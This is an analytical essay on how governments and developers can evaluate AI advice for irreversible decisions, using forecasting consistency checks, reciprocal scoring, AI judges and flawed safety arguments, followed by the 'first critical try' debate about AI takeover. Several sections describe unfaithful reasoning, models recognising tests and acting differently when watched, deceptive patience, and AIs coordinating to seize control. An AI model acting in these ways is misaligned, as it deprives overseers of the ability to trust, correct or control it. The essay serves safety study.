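The results of simulated games depend on which model plays them, and running more games does not change that. Suppose AI captains open fire in 1,200 of 10,000 freighter games. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 11.4% to 12.6%, but it describes only how often this model fires under these instructions. In the experiments by Jensen and colleagues, the share of nuclear threats and strikes ranged from 8% to 23% depending on the model. A government that replaced its AI captain with another could therefore get a very different figure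 with a similarly narrow interval.

Lamparth and colleagues advised against using language models for real military decisions, and Jensen and colleagues do not support using them for nuclear ones. Their objections are strongest when a ministry treats an AI game as a forecast of human behaviour, and weaker when it wants to learn about the AI itself. If the ministry plans to take advice from a particular system, the system's choices in the game are examples of the behaviour it wants to understand, though the system may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Jensen and colleagues add that the ministry should test the system with the same instructions, documents and tools it will have when the ministry uses it, because these can change a model's behaviour.

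A useful test of the AI adviser would vary the features of the crisis that might matter and look for sudden changes in the advice. Six features with two options each, such as whether there is a deadline, whether a radio is jammed and which of two nationalities the freighter's crew has, give 64 versions of the crisis. Running each version 20 times makes 1,280 games. The ministry could also vary the wording of the briefing, and present some versions as an exercise and others as a live request. If the advice switches from "wait" to "intercept" whenever the briefing contains a deadline, officials can ask whether the deadline is a good reason to intercept or just something the model reacts to.

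Researchers can't answer that question with the games alone, but they can use them to narrow 64 versions of the crisis to the few in which the advice changes. A navy could realistically have human teams play those few.

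## Judging the reasoning when the outcome is unknown

People can examine an AI's reasoning before anyone knows how the crisis ends. For example, they can ask whether a deadline is a good reason to intercept a freighter. They can check the AI's answers for contradictions, compare them with other forecasters' answers, or have someone review its argument. Reviewing the argument before the outcome is known also protects the reviewers from outcome bias.

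### Answers that cannot all be right

A *consistency check* looks for contradictions among a model's answers. Suppose the government's AI puts the chance that the two navies exchange fire at 10%. It also gives a 40% chance that the frigate will try to block the boarding, and a 50% chance of an exchange of fire if it does. Those last two figures imply at least a 20% chance of an exchange of fire (0.4 × 0.5). At least one of the three figures is wrong, though the check can't show which.

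In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested whether forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were consistent. They asked each model for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. The two should add to 100%, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 percentage points for 11% of questions and GPT-3.5's for 53%. When they reworded a question without changing its meaning, GPT-4's forecasts differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases.

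The hardest check used conditional probabilities. The chance that two events both happen equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, and the result must be the same whichever event is taken first. GPT-4's two results differed by more than four points in 59% of cases. Both models are long out of date, but Jensen and colleagues found that newer ones still contradict themselves on identical nuclear scenarios.

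Decisions can be inconsistent too. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether to grant bail, then asked again with altered records. For 78 suspects, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on one that was less favorable to the suspect, for example because it included an extra crime. These reversals reveal an error even if we don't know what the suspects would have done on release.

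A system that contradicts itself has made an error, but it may still be a good adviser. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, also contradicts itself. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela on 200,000 such positions. Its evaluation, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, changed by more than 0.5 in about 1 position in 1,100. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did, so a government that checks only a few typical questions could easily miss the worst cases.

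### Does consistency go with accuracy?

A perfectly consistent forecaster can still be wrong about everything. An AI that gives a 1% chance of fighting and a 99% chance of no fighting passes the simplest check, that the probabilities add up to 100%, whether the true risk is 1% or 50%. Consistency is still a useful test if more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate in practice.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten kinds of check on eight models, run with and without written reasoning. They measured contradictions by how much money a bettor could be sure of winning from them. If an AI gives 60% to "the frigate will fire" and 60% to "the frigate will not fire", it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the frigate fires, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't.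 A bettor who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out exactly one dollar.

Their actual measure refines this bet to penalize contradictions about small probabilities more heavily. If an AI gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the total is ten points over 100%. If it gives them 1% and 89%, the total is ten points under, but the measure scores this as more than five times as bad. This is reasonable, because an 89% chance of the opposite implies an 11% chance of the event, so the AI has put the same small risk at both 1% and 11%.

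OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the simplest check more than half the time, with answers at least as contradictory as 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score on questions with known answers. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Passed by always answering 50%? | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
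|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording changes nothing | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | An event is no likelier than something it guarantees | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | Chance of the first × chance of the second given the first = chance of both | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional chain | The same for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
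| All ten checks | | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several checks. This strategy passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional check, which requires the probability of A and B to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. The two conditional checks, both of which this strategy fails, had the strongest links to accuracy. An evaluator with time for only one kind of check should probably choose a conditional one.

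The correlations come from a small group of similar models, and they arise partly because better models do better at most things. Scores on the MMLU exam also predicted forecasting accuracy, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. All ten checks together predicted it only slightly better than MMLU scores did when inconsistency was scored with the betting measure. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency had stronger correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66.

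Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the contradictions that a bettor could exploit. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or against real outcomes. Fluri and colleagues had found a similarly mixed result when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Its large negation errors fell from 11% to 3% of questions, but its errors on the hardest check rose from 59% to 69%.

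A developer who trains an AI to pass consistency checks can therefore spoil them as evidence. The AI may learn to make its answers match without learning anything more about the world. A government would do better to use checks that the developer has never seen, and to treat a pass as the absence of one kind of bad news. (Wang's theorem already excludes any guarantee of calibration from data without outcomes.)

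### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Whereas consistency checks compare an AI's answers only with each other, *reciprocal scoring* compares a forecaster's answers with those of other skilled people. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can ever settle, such as how many lives a policy would have saved. An organiser divides forecasters with strong track records into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster then earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

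Scoring a forecaster on how well she predicts another group's answer can reward honesty, even though it seems to reward conformity. If she can't talk to the group, she has to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence. If she thinks its members are skilled and trying to get the answer right, her best guess about their answer is her own best estimate of the truth.

The scheme could also reward laziness. If all the forecasters expect each other to answer zero, then answering zero wins the prize. Karger and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious is enough to prevent this, because the others can match her answer only by doing the work themselves.

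The researchers tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast things like temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each participant's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group (p = 0.03).

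The experiment tested the method under easier conditions than those it is meant for. Participants had to match the forecasts of superforecasters, who were themselves competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would soon have answers. On a question that nobody can settle, both groups would be trying to match each other's forecasts, and neither would be rewarded for accuracy.

Reciprocal scoring is useful for a one-time decision because it can score forecasts about options that are never chosen. A government can ask both groups for the chance of fighting if the navy intercepts now and if it waits, and score both forecasts immediately, without taking the more dangerous option to find out whether the forecast for it was honest. In their second study, Karger and colleagues used the method this way, asking two teams of a dozen top forecasters how 13 policies or sets of policies would affect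 American COVID-19 deaths. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it for judgments about threats to humanity's survival.

The method fails when both groups make the same mistake. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Her best forecast is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π).

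If everybody's information is right on average, as the model assumes, the two estimates are the same and an analyst reports what she believes. But suppose all the analysts in both groups have read an outdated intelligence report stating that the frigate's captain needs permission to fire. They put the chance of fighting at 10% and win their prizes because their estimates match closely.

Suppose one analyst knows the captain's orders have changed and thinks the chance is 30%. If she cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best forecast is (30% + 9 × 10%) / 10, or 12%. The scheme therefore rewards her for withholding most of what she knows, even though she is the only person who has found the mistake.

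Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But this calculation doesn't hold when people miss a fact for the same reason, such as reading the same report. Two teams of copies of the same AI would be an extreme case, because they would miss almost all the same facts.

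### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

A government might instead ask experienced people whether the AI's advice looks right. Kahneman and Klein (2009) came from two traditions that often seemed opposed, one known for studying the errors of intuition and the other for studying its successes. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, they agreed that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign that their judgment is right, and that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns.

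*Naturalistic Decision-making or Algorithmic Practice* (2009), a short summary of an article, emphasises that learning the patterns takes practice and prompt feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler report a clear consensus among researchers that expertise in decision making emerges only under specifiable conditions.

An officer who has searched five hundred merchant ships meets those conditions for guessing where a crew has hidden something, because each search shows within hours whether the guess was right. If the officer thinks the AI has misread the freighter's cargo, the government should listen. A diplomat who has studied the rival state for thirty years may know far more of its history than anyone else involved. But she has seen very few confrontations like this one, and often learned years later, if at all, why the rival's leaders acted as they did. She can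 point out factual errors in the AI's case, but her feeling that the rival will back down deserves much less weight.

An evaluator can apply the same two conditions to the AI. A model can practise chess or programming millions of times and get an immediate result each time. Nobody can give it a million naval crises with true outcomes, and if it practises on simulated ones, it learns the patterns of the simulation. How a system learned a skill is better evidence of its judgment than how confident it sounds, and an evaluator can find this out without waiting for a crisis to end.

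### AI judges and the rules they follow

Expert reviewers are scarce, so developers often use one AI to grade another. Earlier studies found that AI judges can be biased towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) argues that research has concentrated on which AI should judge and has neglected how much freedom the judge should have, a question that wargame designers have debated for two centuries.

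Epstein tested this on 378 actions from nine runs of a scripted exercise about a real cybersecurity incident. For each action, a player stated the odds of success, the adjudicator turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only how the adjudicator set the target. In one version the target came from a rulebook, and in others an AI could adjust the rulebook's number or choose its own.

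When Epstein ran the same AI judge twice, 3% to 6% of the outcomes differed between runs if the judge started from the rulebook's number, and 14% to 16% differed if it was free to choose. Replacing Anthropic's Opus 5 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than rerunning the same judge did, and nine games are too few to confirm so small a difference. The judge's instructions therefore seem to matter more than the choice between these two models. The targets must have changed more often than the outcomes, because a new target changes the outcome only if the roll falls between the old target and the new one.

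Averages hid much of this. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. A developer comparing two models might not mind, since the errors largely cancel, but a government making one decision gets a single ruling, with no others to offset an error. The panel also recorded how far its members disagreed, but the amount of disagreement did not show which rulings were fragile.

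Epstein measured how stable the rulings were, not whether they were correct. Fixed rules can produce the same ruling every time even when it is badly wrong. Tighter rules would make an AI reviewer of crisis advice more repeatable, but they could also make it miss a danger that the people who wrote the rules hadn't thought of. It would make sense to use one judge with fixed criteria to decide whether the advice passes and another without fixed criteria to look for problems, and to have people check the second judge's objections.

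### The chance that the argument is wrong

Reviewers may find nothing wrong with the AI's case and still have missed something. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter when an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

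A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

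Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. An influential analysis of whether an American particle accelerator could destroy the Earth used about thirty steps of reasoning to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The analysis did have a gap, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth without accounting for the fact that people could only observe a planet that had survived. Two researchers were the first to publish this objection, after the accelerator had been running for five years. They corrected for it and found an even lower risk.

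The most uncertain number in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument does not make disaster likely, and someone with other good reasons to expect safety could put this number far below 1 in 1,000. The formula can't determine the right value, but it shows that this value matters much more than whether the report's own figure should be one in a billion or one in ten billion.

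A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose the second argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a billion if either argument is sound. The chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100,000. If the chance of disaster when both fail is still 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls from about one in a million to about one in 90 million. Two arguments that share a false assumption provide much less protection, because the same error undermines both.

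The correction hardly matters unless the estimated probability is very small. Suppose the argument behind the AI's freighter advice has a 6% chance of being flawed. If the chance of an exchange of fire would be 20% in that case, the AI's estimate of 10% should rise only to 10.6%. But if the AI also gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the crisis ends in nuclear war, and the chance would be 1 in 100 if its argument were flawed, the corrected figure is about 7 in 10,000. The government should therefore worry most about hidden errors when the AI rates a disaster as very unlikely.

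The AI's record can help estimate one of these numbers. If experts had thoroughly checked 300 of its comparable arguments and found no serious flaw, the zero-failure rule would support a flaw rate below 1%. That bound is useful, but it is far too high to justify accepting a claim of "one in a billion" as stated.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb wondered whether the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to make more of them fuse, until the reaction had spread around the world. The decision to run the first test, in July 1945, could be made only once. A year later, a report by three Manhattan Project scientists set out the case against such a catastrophe and concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire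 with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts.

They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for instance, that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the figure for one of the most energetic reactions they considered. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at the worst point. Reaching that point would have meant heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to about 100 billion degrees, far beyond the capability of any bomb then under consideration.

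If their argument was sound, the chance of disaster was essentially zero, so any remaining risk lay in the second term of the formula. Ord and colleagues separate three ways an argument can fail: the underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or somebody may have miscalculated. Here the theory was well established and other physicists could redo the calculations. The model was the weakest part. The three scientists acknowledged that they could not completely exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations.

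The case was nevertheless strong because it had several layers. If the scientists had underestimated the energy from fusion, the bomb would still have been too small to heat enough air. If they had underestimated the bomb, radiation losses would still have kept the atmosphere from igniting. These layers were not fully independent, since the same people worked on both with the same physics, but one mistake would probably not have made the conclusion wrong. Calculations in 1979 confirmed the conclusion and also found that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

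### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of five or six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, while Ord and colleagues give the predicted range as four to eight. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

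The designers understood the relevant nuclear physics, but their model left out a reaction. They expected only the lithium-6, which made up 40% of the lithium in the fuel, to contribute much to the explosion. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which also reacted and, according to Ord and colleagues, supplied most of the energy.

Repeating the calculation more carefully would not have helped, because the designers had left out the lithium-7 reaction. Consistency checks would probably have missed the omission too, since a model without that reaction can be coherent. Under reciprocal scoring, two teams of weapons physicists who both left it out would have been rewarded for correctly predicting each other's estimate of six megatons. The most useful reviewer would have asked what the other 60% of the lithium would do, and then arranged an experiment to find out.

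The 1946 report also left more room for error than the Bravo estimate did. Bravo's yield was at least two and a half times the figure that Brookings gives. An error of that size in the gains from fusion would have eliminated the 1946 report's narrowest margin of 1.6, but not the separate obstacle that no bomb could heat enough air. The Bravo estimate had no second safeguard. A government reading an AI's reassuring analysis can ask, for each important assumption, whether the rest of the argument would still give reason to think the risk is low if that assumption were wrong.

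### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Reviewers can read the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, but that reasoning may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not describe what actually led to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The rest of the time, a reviewer would have read an explanation that omitted the hint, even though it had changed the answer.

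More recent evidence doesn't suggest the problem has gone away. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 figures, Claude Opus 4.6 often identified tests when asked but rarely mentioned the possibility unprompted. This comparison is less direct than the hint experiment because the question itself may have made the model suspicious. Mythos 5's poor reasons for treating its target as simulated also look more like justification than an attempt to find the truth.

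How much this matters depends on how the reviewers use the text. If the AI argues that a freighter can't reach port before dark, they can check the freighter's speed and position themselves, and how the AI arrived at the idea doesn't matter. But if the AI writes that it weighed the captain's likely reactions and judged the risk acceptable, they can't reproduce that judgment. They have to rely on the text as a record of what the AI considered, and the hint experiment shows that such a record can have serious gaps.

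Evaluators can test for those gaps by changing the facts. Suppose the AI advises the government to wait and gives the jammed radio as its main reason. Evaluators can rerun the case with the radio working. If the AI still advises waiting, the radio may have mattered less than the AI claimed, although another good reason could also have been enough. They can then change something the AI never mentioned, such as the nationality of the freighter's crew. If the advice repeatedly switches from "wait" to "intercept" when only the nationality changes, the AI's explanation left out something that affected the decision.

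## The argument that the first critical AI deployment must succeed

A government that distrusts its AI's advice about the freighter can ignore the advice, but a developer that releases an AI able to take control from people may be unable to switch it off, because an AI that has taken control could prevent that. The developer therefore needs evidence about what the AI will try to do, as well as how good its judgment is. Researchers call an AI *aligned* if it tries to do what its developers intend. The *first critical try* is the first deployment in which nobody could correct an alignment failure afterwards.

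Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this idea a central place in a list of dangers he published in 2022. He returned to it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) His argument has four steps:

1. At some point, people will run an AI, or a group of AIs, that could disempower humanity if it tried.
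2. If it tries and succeeds, people will not get to correct the mistake and start again.
3. Everything people tested before that point was unable to disempower humanity.
4. Confidence in the AI must therefore carry over from tests that people could survive to a condition that nobody has tested.

The claim about earlier tests is true almost by definition, since testing an AI that could disempower humanity would itself be the critical try. The conclusion is about evidence and doesn't address how likely the AI is to turn against people. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is very likely for other reasons, including how little researchers understand about what happens inside an AI. In 2022 he wrote that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which alignment ideas succeed.

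### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky supports the argument with three historical failures, including the loss of the Viking 1 lander. NASA launched Viking 1 in 1975, and the lander worked on Mars for six years. Engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio so they could fix some faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a repair system does not make a distant machine accessible, because once the system fails, nobody can use it to repair itself. A developer that plans to retrain or switch off a misbehaving AI also depends on a repair system, and the AI might attack that system.

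(Yudkowsky writes that the antenna had been pointing at an orbiter. In fact NASA had shut down the last Viking orbiter in 1980, and the lander was sending its signals straight to Earth. The lesson is the same.)

Viking 1 is also a good example for his opponents. NASA had never tried to land on Mars before, and it designed the lander to work for only about three months. Both Viking landers reached the surface safely and worked far longer than that.

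NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft, in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators could not examine the wreck, but they thought the most likely cause was a slow leak through valves during the eleven-month flight, which let fuel and oxidiser mix in the pipes and react. Yudkowsky stresses that NASA had experience with other spacecraft, knew the relevant physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of leaking in zero gravity. The official inquiry also criticised NASA for relying too much on designs that had worked in satellites near Earth, where conditions were different.

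The third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its frontier in 1929. In May 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, which French commanders had expected to slow an invader, and France fell within weeks. Yudkowsky takes this to show that a country can prepare in many ways, learn from an earlier war and still get only one chance to find out whether its preparations were right.

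Some commenters disputed this history. One, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, objected that the forts did their job of pushing the German attack into Belgium, where the French army met it and lost. Yudkowsky replied that French commanders had dismissed war games that pointed to the Ardennes, and that this mistake was enough to lose the war. Both points can be true. Yudkowsky is wrong, though, that the Line also covered the borders with countries Germany might invade first, because France had only light defences along most of the Belgian frontier. The Maginot Line is therefore a better example of a strategy with one false assumption than of forts that failed under attack.

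Another commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and that its plan worked. Having a single try doesn't make failure likely if the task is feasible. Yudkowsky chose three failures, so his cases can't show how often first attempts fail. A former aerospace engineer estimated in a comment that, until about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats, which are very small satellites that universities often build, never made contact or went silent within days. That failure rate would be terrible for something that must not fail, but it is far from certain failure.

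### When a single try is worth worrying about

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed what people mean by a critical try. Under a literal definition, critical tries are very common. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because it relies on the assumption that the water contains no deadly poison, and anyone who is wrong about that will not live to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true.

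People also sometimes succeed at complicated things the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in similar enough but less dangerous situations. Two months before the first landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface and came back. Carlsmith concludes that the real worry about AI is whether developers can learn enough from lower-stakes cases, which he distinguishes from the mere fact that they can't learn from a fatal failure.

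He also points out that success may not depend on skill. Suppose a developer can't tell whether its AI is aligned or only pretending to be aligned until it has more power. Ordinary training may never produce such pretence, in which case the release would go well even though the developer hadn't solved the problem. But a developer that doesn't know this is still taking a serious risk.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a group that forecasts AI development, treats "first" as a matter of degree. If no rocket has reached space before, the first one to go into orbit faces a vacuum and months of weightlessness for the first time. If ten identical capsules have already carried astronauts to the space station and back, the eleventh flight is new only in who is on board. A deployment is worrying when a failure would be unacceptable and the conditions differ from earlier ones in ways that matter.

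Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next and an aligned generation could produce a misaligned successor. If two tries each have a one in three chance of failure, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 56%. The chance would be lower if the same methods tended to work both times or fail both times.

Over many generations, the total risk of failure depends on whether people get better at the task. If the risk stays at 10% per generation, the chance of at least one failure in ten generations is 65%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the total never exceeds about 19%.

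### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

The first step of the argument is that some AI, or group of AIs, will be able to take over. Carlsmith calls this ability a *decisive strategic advantage* and distinguishes four kinds, which differ in how many AIs have to act and whether they have to cooperate.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | How people might prevent it |
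|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries | Keep the rest of the world much stronger than any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to try together | Prevent secret communication, and rely less on AIs to guard other AIs |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power at about the same time, without an agreement | Keep enough power and defences outside the AIs' control, which is hard |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a longer period, without an agreement | Notice and reverse each attempt before the next |

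Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly avoid ever giving one AI a unilateral advantage and should try to. This is harder than it may sound because he counts copies of an AI as one AI if they share the same goals, so a developer running a hundred thousand such copies is running one very large agent.

Preventing one AI from being able to take over alone can leave people vulnerable to several AIs acting together. Suppose a company's most capable AI could break into any computer network that people defend. The company uses three other AIs to guard the networks, so the first can no longer take over alone. But if all four cooperated, nobody else could stop them. To reduce this risk, the company could block private messages between the AIs and use ordinary security software and human guards wherever possible. Carlsmith expects these measures to become less effective as AIs become more capable and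 do more work that people can't follow.

AIs might also act at the same time without any plan. A war could weaken governments and give many AIs the same opportunity, or others could join one AI's visible attempt before it fails. Blocking communication between AIs would not prevent this, but more time between attempts would help. If one AI escapes a company's control six months before another, people may have dealt with the first by the time the second escapes. They would have much less chance of doing so if the escapes were days apart.

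Yudkowsky objects to treating many AIs as a solution because he expects superintelligent AIs to negotiate arrangements that suit all of them but leave people out. He adds that a plan to balance AIs against each other is itself a critical try, because people don't get another chance if it fails. That is a fair point about the plan as a whole, but people can learn from some failures if the world can survive any one AI's attempt. They may not get that chance in a world with a single dominant AI.

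### Ten dollars and a billion dollars

In Yudkowsky's analogy, an owner who wants to know whether a trustee will look after a billion dollars can't find out by lending the trustee ten dollars. The analogy works even if the trustee is the same person with the same abilities both times, because a dishonest trustee can work out that ten dollars isn't worth stealing and that returning it may lead to a larger loan.

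Repeating the test doesn't help distinguish a patient thief from an honest person. If both are equally certain to return ten dollars, each returned loan has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1. A thousand such ratios multiplied together are still 1 to 1, so the owner knows no more than before. A careless thief who kept the money 1% of the time would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of returning all thousand loans. Repeated tests can therefore rule out a careless or impulsive thief, but not one who is waiting.

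The main difference between testing an AI and testing a spacecraft is that the AI may be able to tell when it is being tested. Engineers can test a capsule with a dummy of the right weight because the capsule works the same way whoever is inside. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine capsule software with a hidden setting that is 1 in every test and 0 when astronauts are aboard, and that affects many other parts of the program. An AI with evaluation awareness could have something like that setting. Even if its developers hide every sign of a test, the AI could notice that it has no real opportunity to take over.

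An AI's motives could also change without deception. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might behave well throughout testing, but then start to think differently when thousands of copies spend months making discoveries and debating strategy with each other. A short test would miss this change.

The owner could raise the loan to $1,000 and then $100,000, but only up to an amount the owner can afford to lose. Another approach is to look for the motive directly. Kokotajlo puts much of his remaining hope in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, because a developer that catches an AI planning to take over turns a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another commenter doubted that this would be enough, because a company that fears its competitors may carry on despite the warning.

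### Learning something and learning enough

In a reply to the 2022 version of the argument, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected them to learn a lot. Sam Marks, who now studies alignment at Anthropic, made a similar complaint. He added that AIs may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise.

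Yudkowsky denies that he ever meant the stronger claim. In his 2026 essay, he says that earlier probes helped with Mars Observer and that the mission would have failed sooner without them, but that humanity "had not learned enough" to get that spacecraft to Mars. Several commenters took his central point to be that experiments are valuable but will not be enough.

His 2022 list was more specific about what success would require. Researchers would have to predict every dangerous problem that will appear in stronger AIs, deliberately produce those problems in weaker ones, and find solutions that still work as AIs become more capable. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be about 51%.

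Marks clarified in the comments on the 2026 essay that he agrees there will be critical tries. He thinks each level of capability carries some probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker AIs can substantially change that probability. Such preparation includes studying alignment, making the world harder to attack, and having weaker AIs do useful safety research. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use that time, and how much those AIs resemble the later ones. He described his disagreement with Yudkowsky as quantitative and wrote that the essay had not changed his mind about the quantity.

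The total risk depends heavily on the probability, c, that what developers learned in tests holds at the critical try. If r is the chance of disaster when it holds and f the chance when it doesn't, the formula that Ord and colleagues use for possibly flawed safety arguments gives a total risk of c × r + (1 − c) × f. Suppose 30,000 clean tests support a value of r below 1 in 10,000. If c is 80% and f is 50%, the total risk is about 10%, almost all of it from the possibility that the lessons don't carry over. Another million clean tests would reduce r but leave the total at about 10%, while raising c to 99% would cut it to about 0.5%. Yudkowsky in effect believes c is low and f is close to 1, while Christiano and Marks expect research on weaker AIs to raise c.

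Yudkowsky argues that c must be low because the change from AIs that can't kill everyone to AIs that can will be far greater than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. He may be right about the size of the change, but that alone doesn't determine how much carries over. Apollo 11 differed from every earlier flight in thousands of details, and most of them didn't matter. Historical analogies can show that a small overlooked difference is sometimes fatal, but not how many such differences there will be between one generation of AI and the next.

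Gradual progress isn't necessarily reassuring either. One commenter compared it to testing whether a nuclear weapon could ignite the atmosphere by starting with a bomb a tenth as powerful. If nothing happens, that does little to show that the full-sized bomb is safe. That is true if the test only records whether the atmosphere caught fire. But if physicists could also measure how fast the air gains and loses energy, they could calculate what a larger bomb would do. Similarly, good behavior from a series of increasingly capable AIs is weaker evidence than an explanation of why they behave well that correctly predicts what each new one will do.

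### When no single decision matters much

Part of the alignment problem doesn't involve critical tries. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. An AI that answers routine customer complaints may be in a low-stakes situation. If customers start to complain about a new product, the AI may answer badly for a week, but the company can then train it on the new complaints.

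This handles distribution shift without anyone having to predict it. The cost of each adjustment is small, so the developer can wait for the new cases to arrive and learn from them. Christiano expresses the goal as a limit on how far the AI's total results can fall short of those of an aligned AI:

ρ × k × √T.

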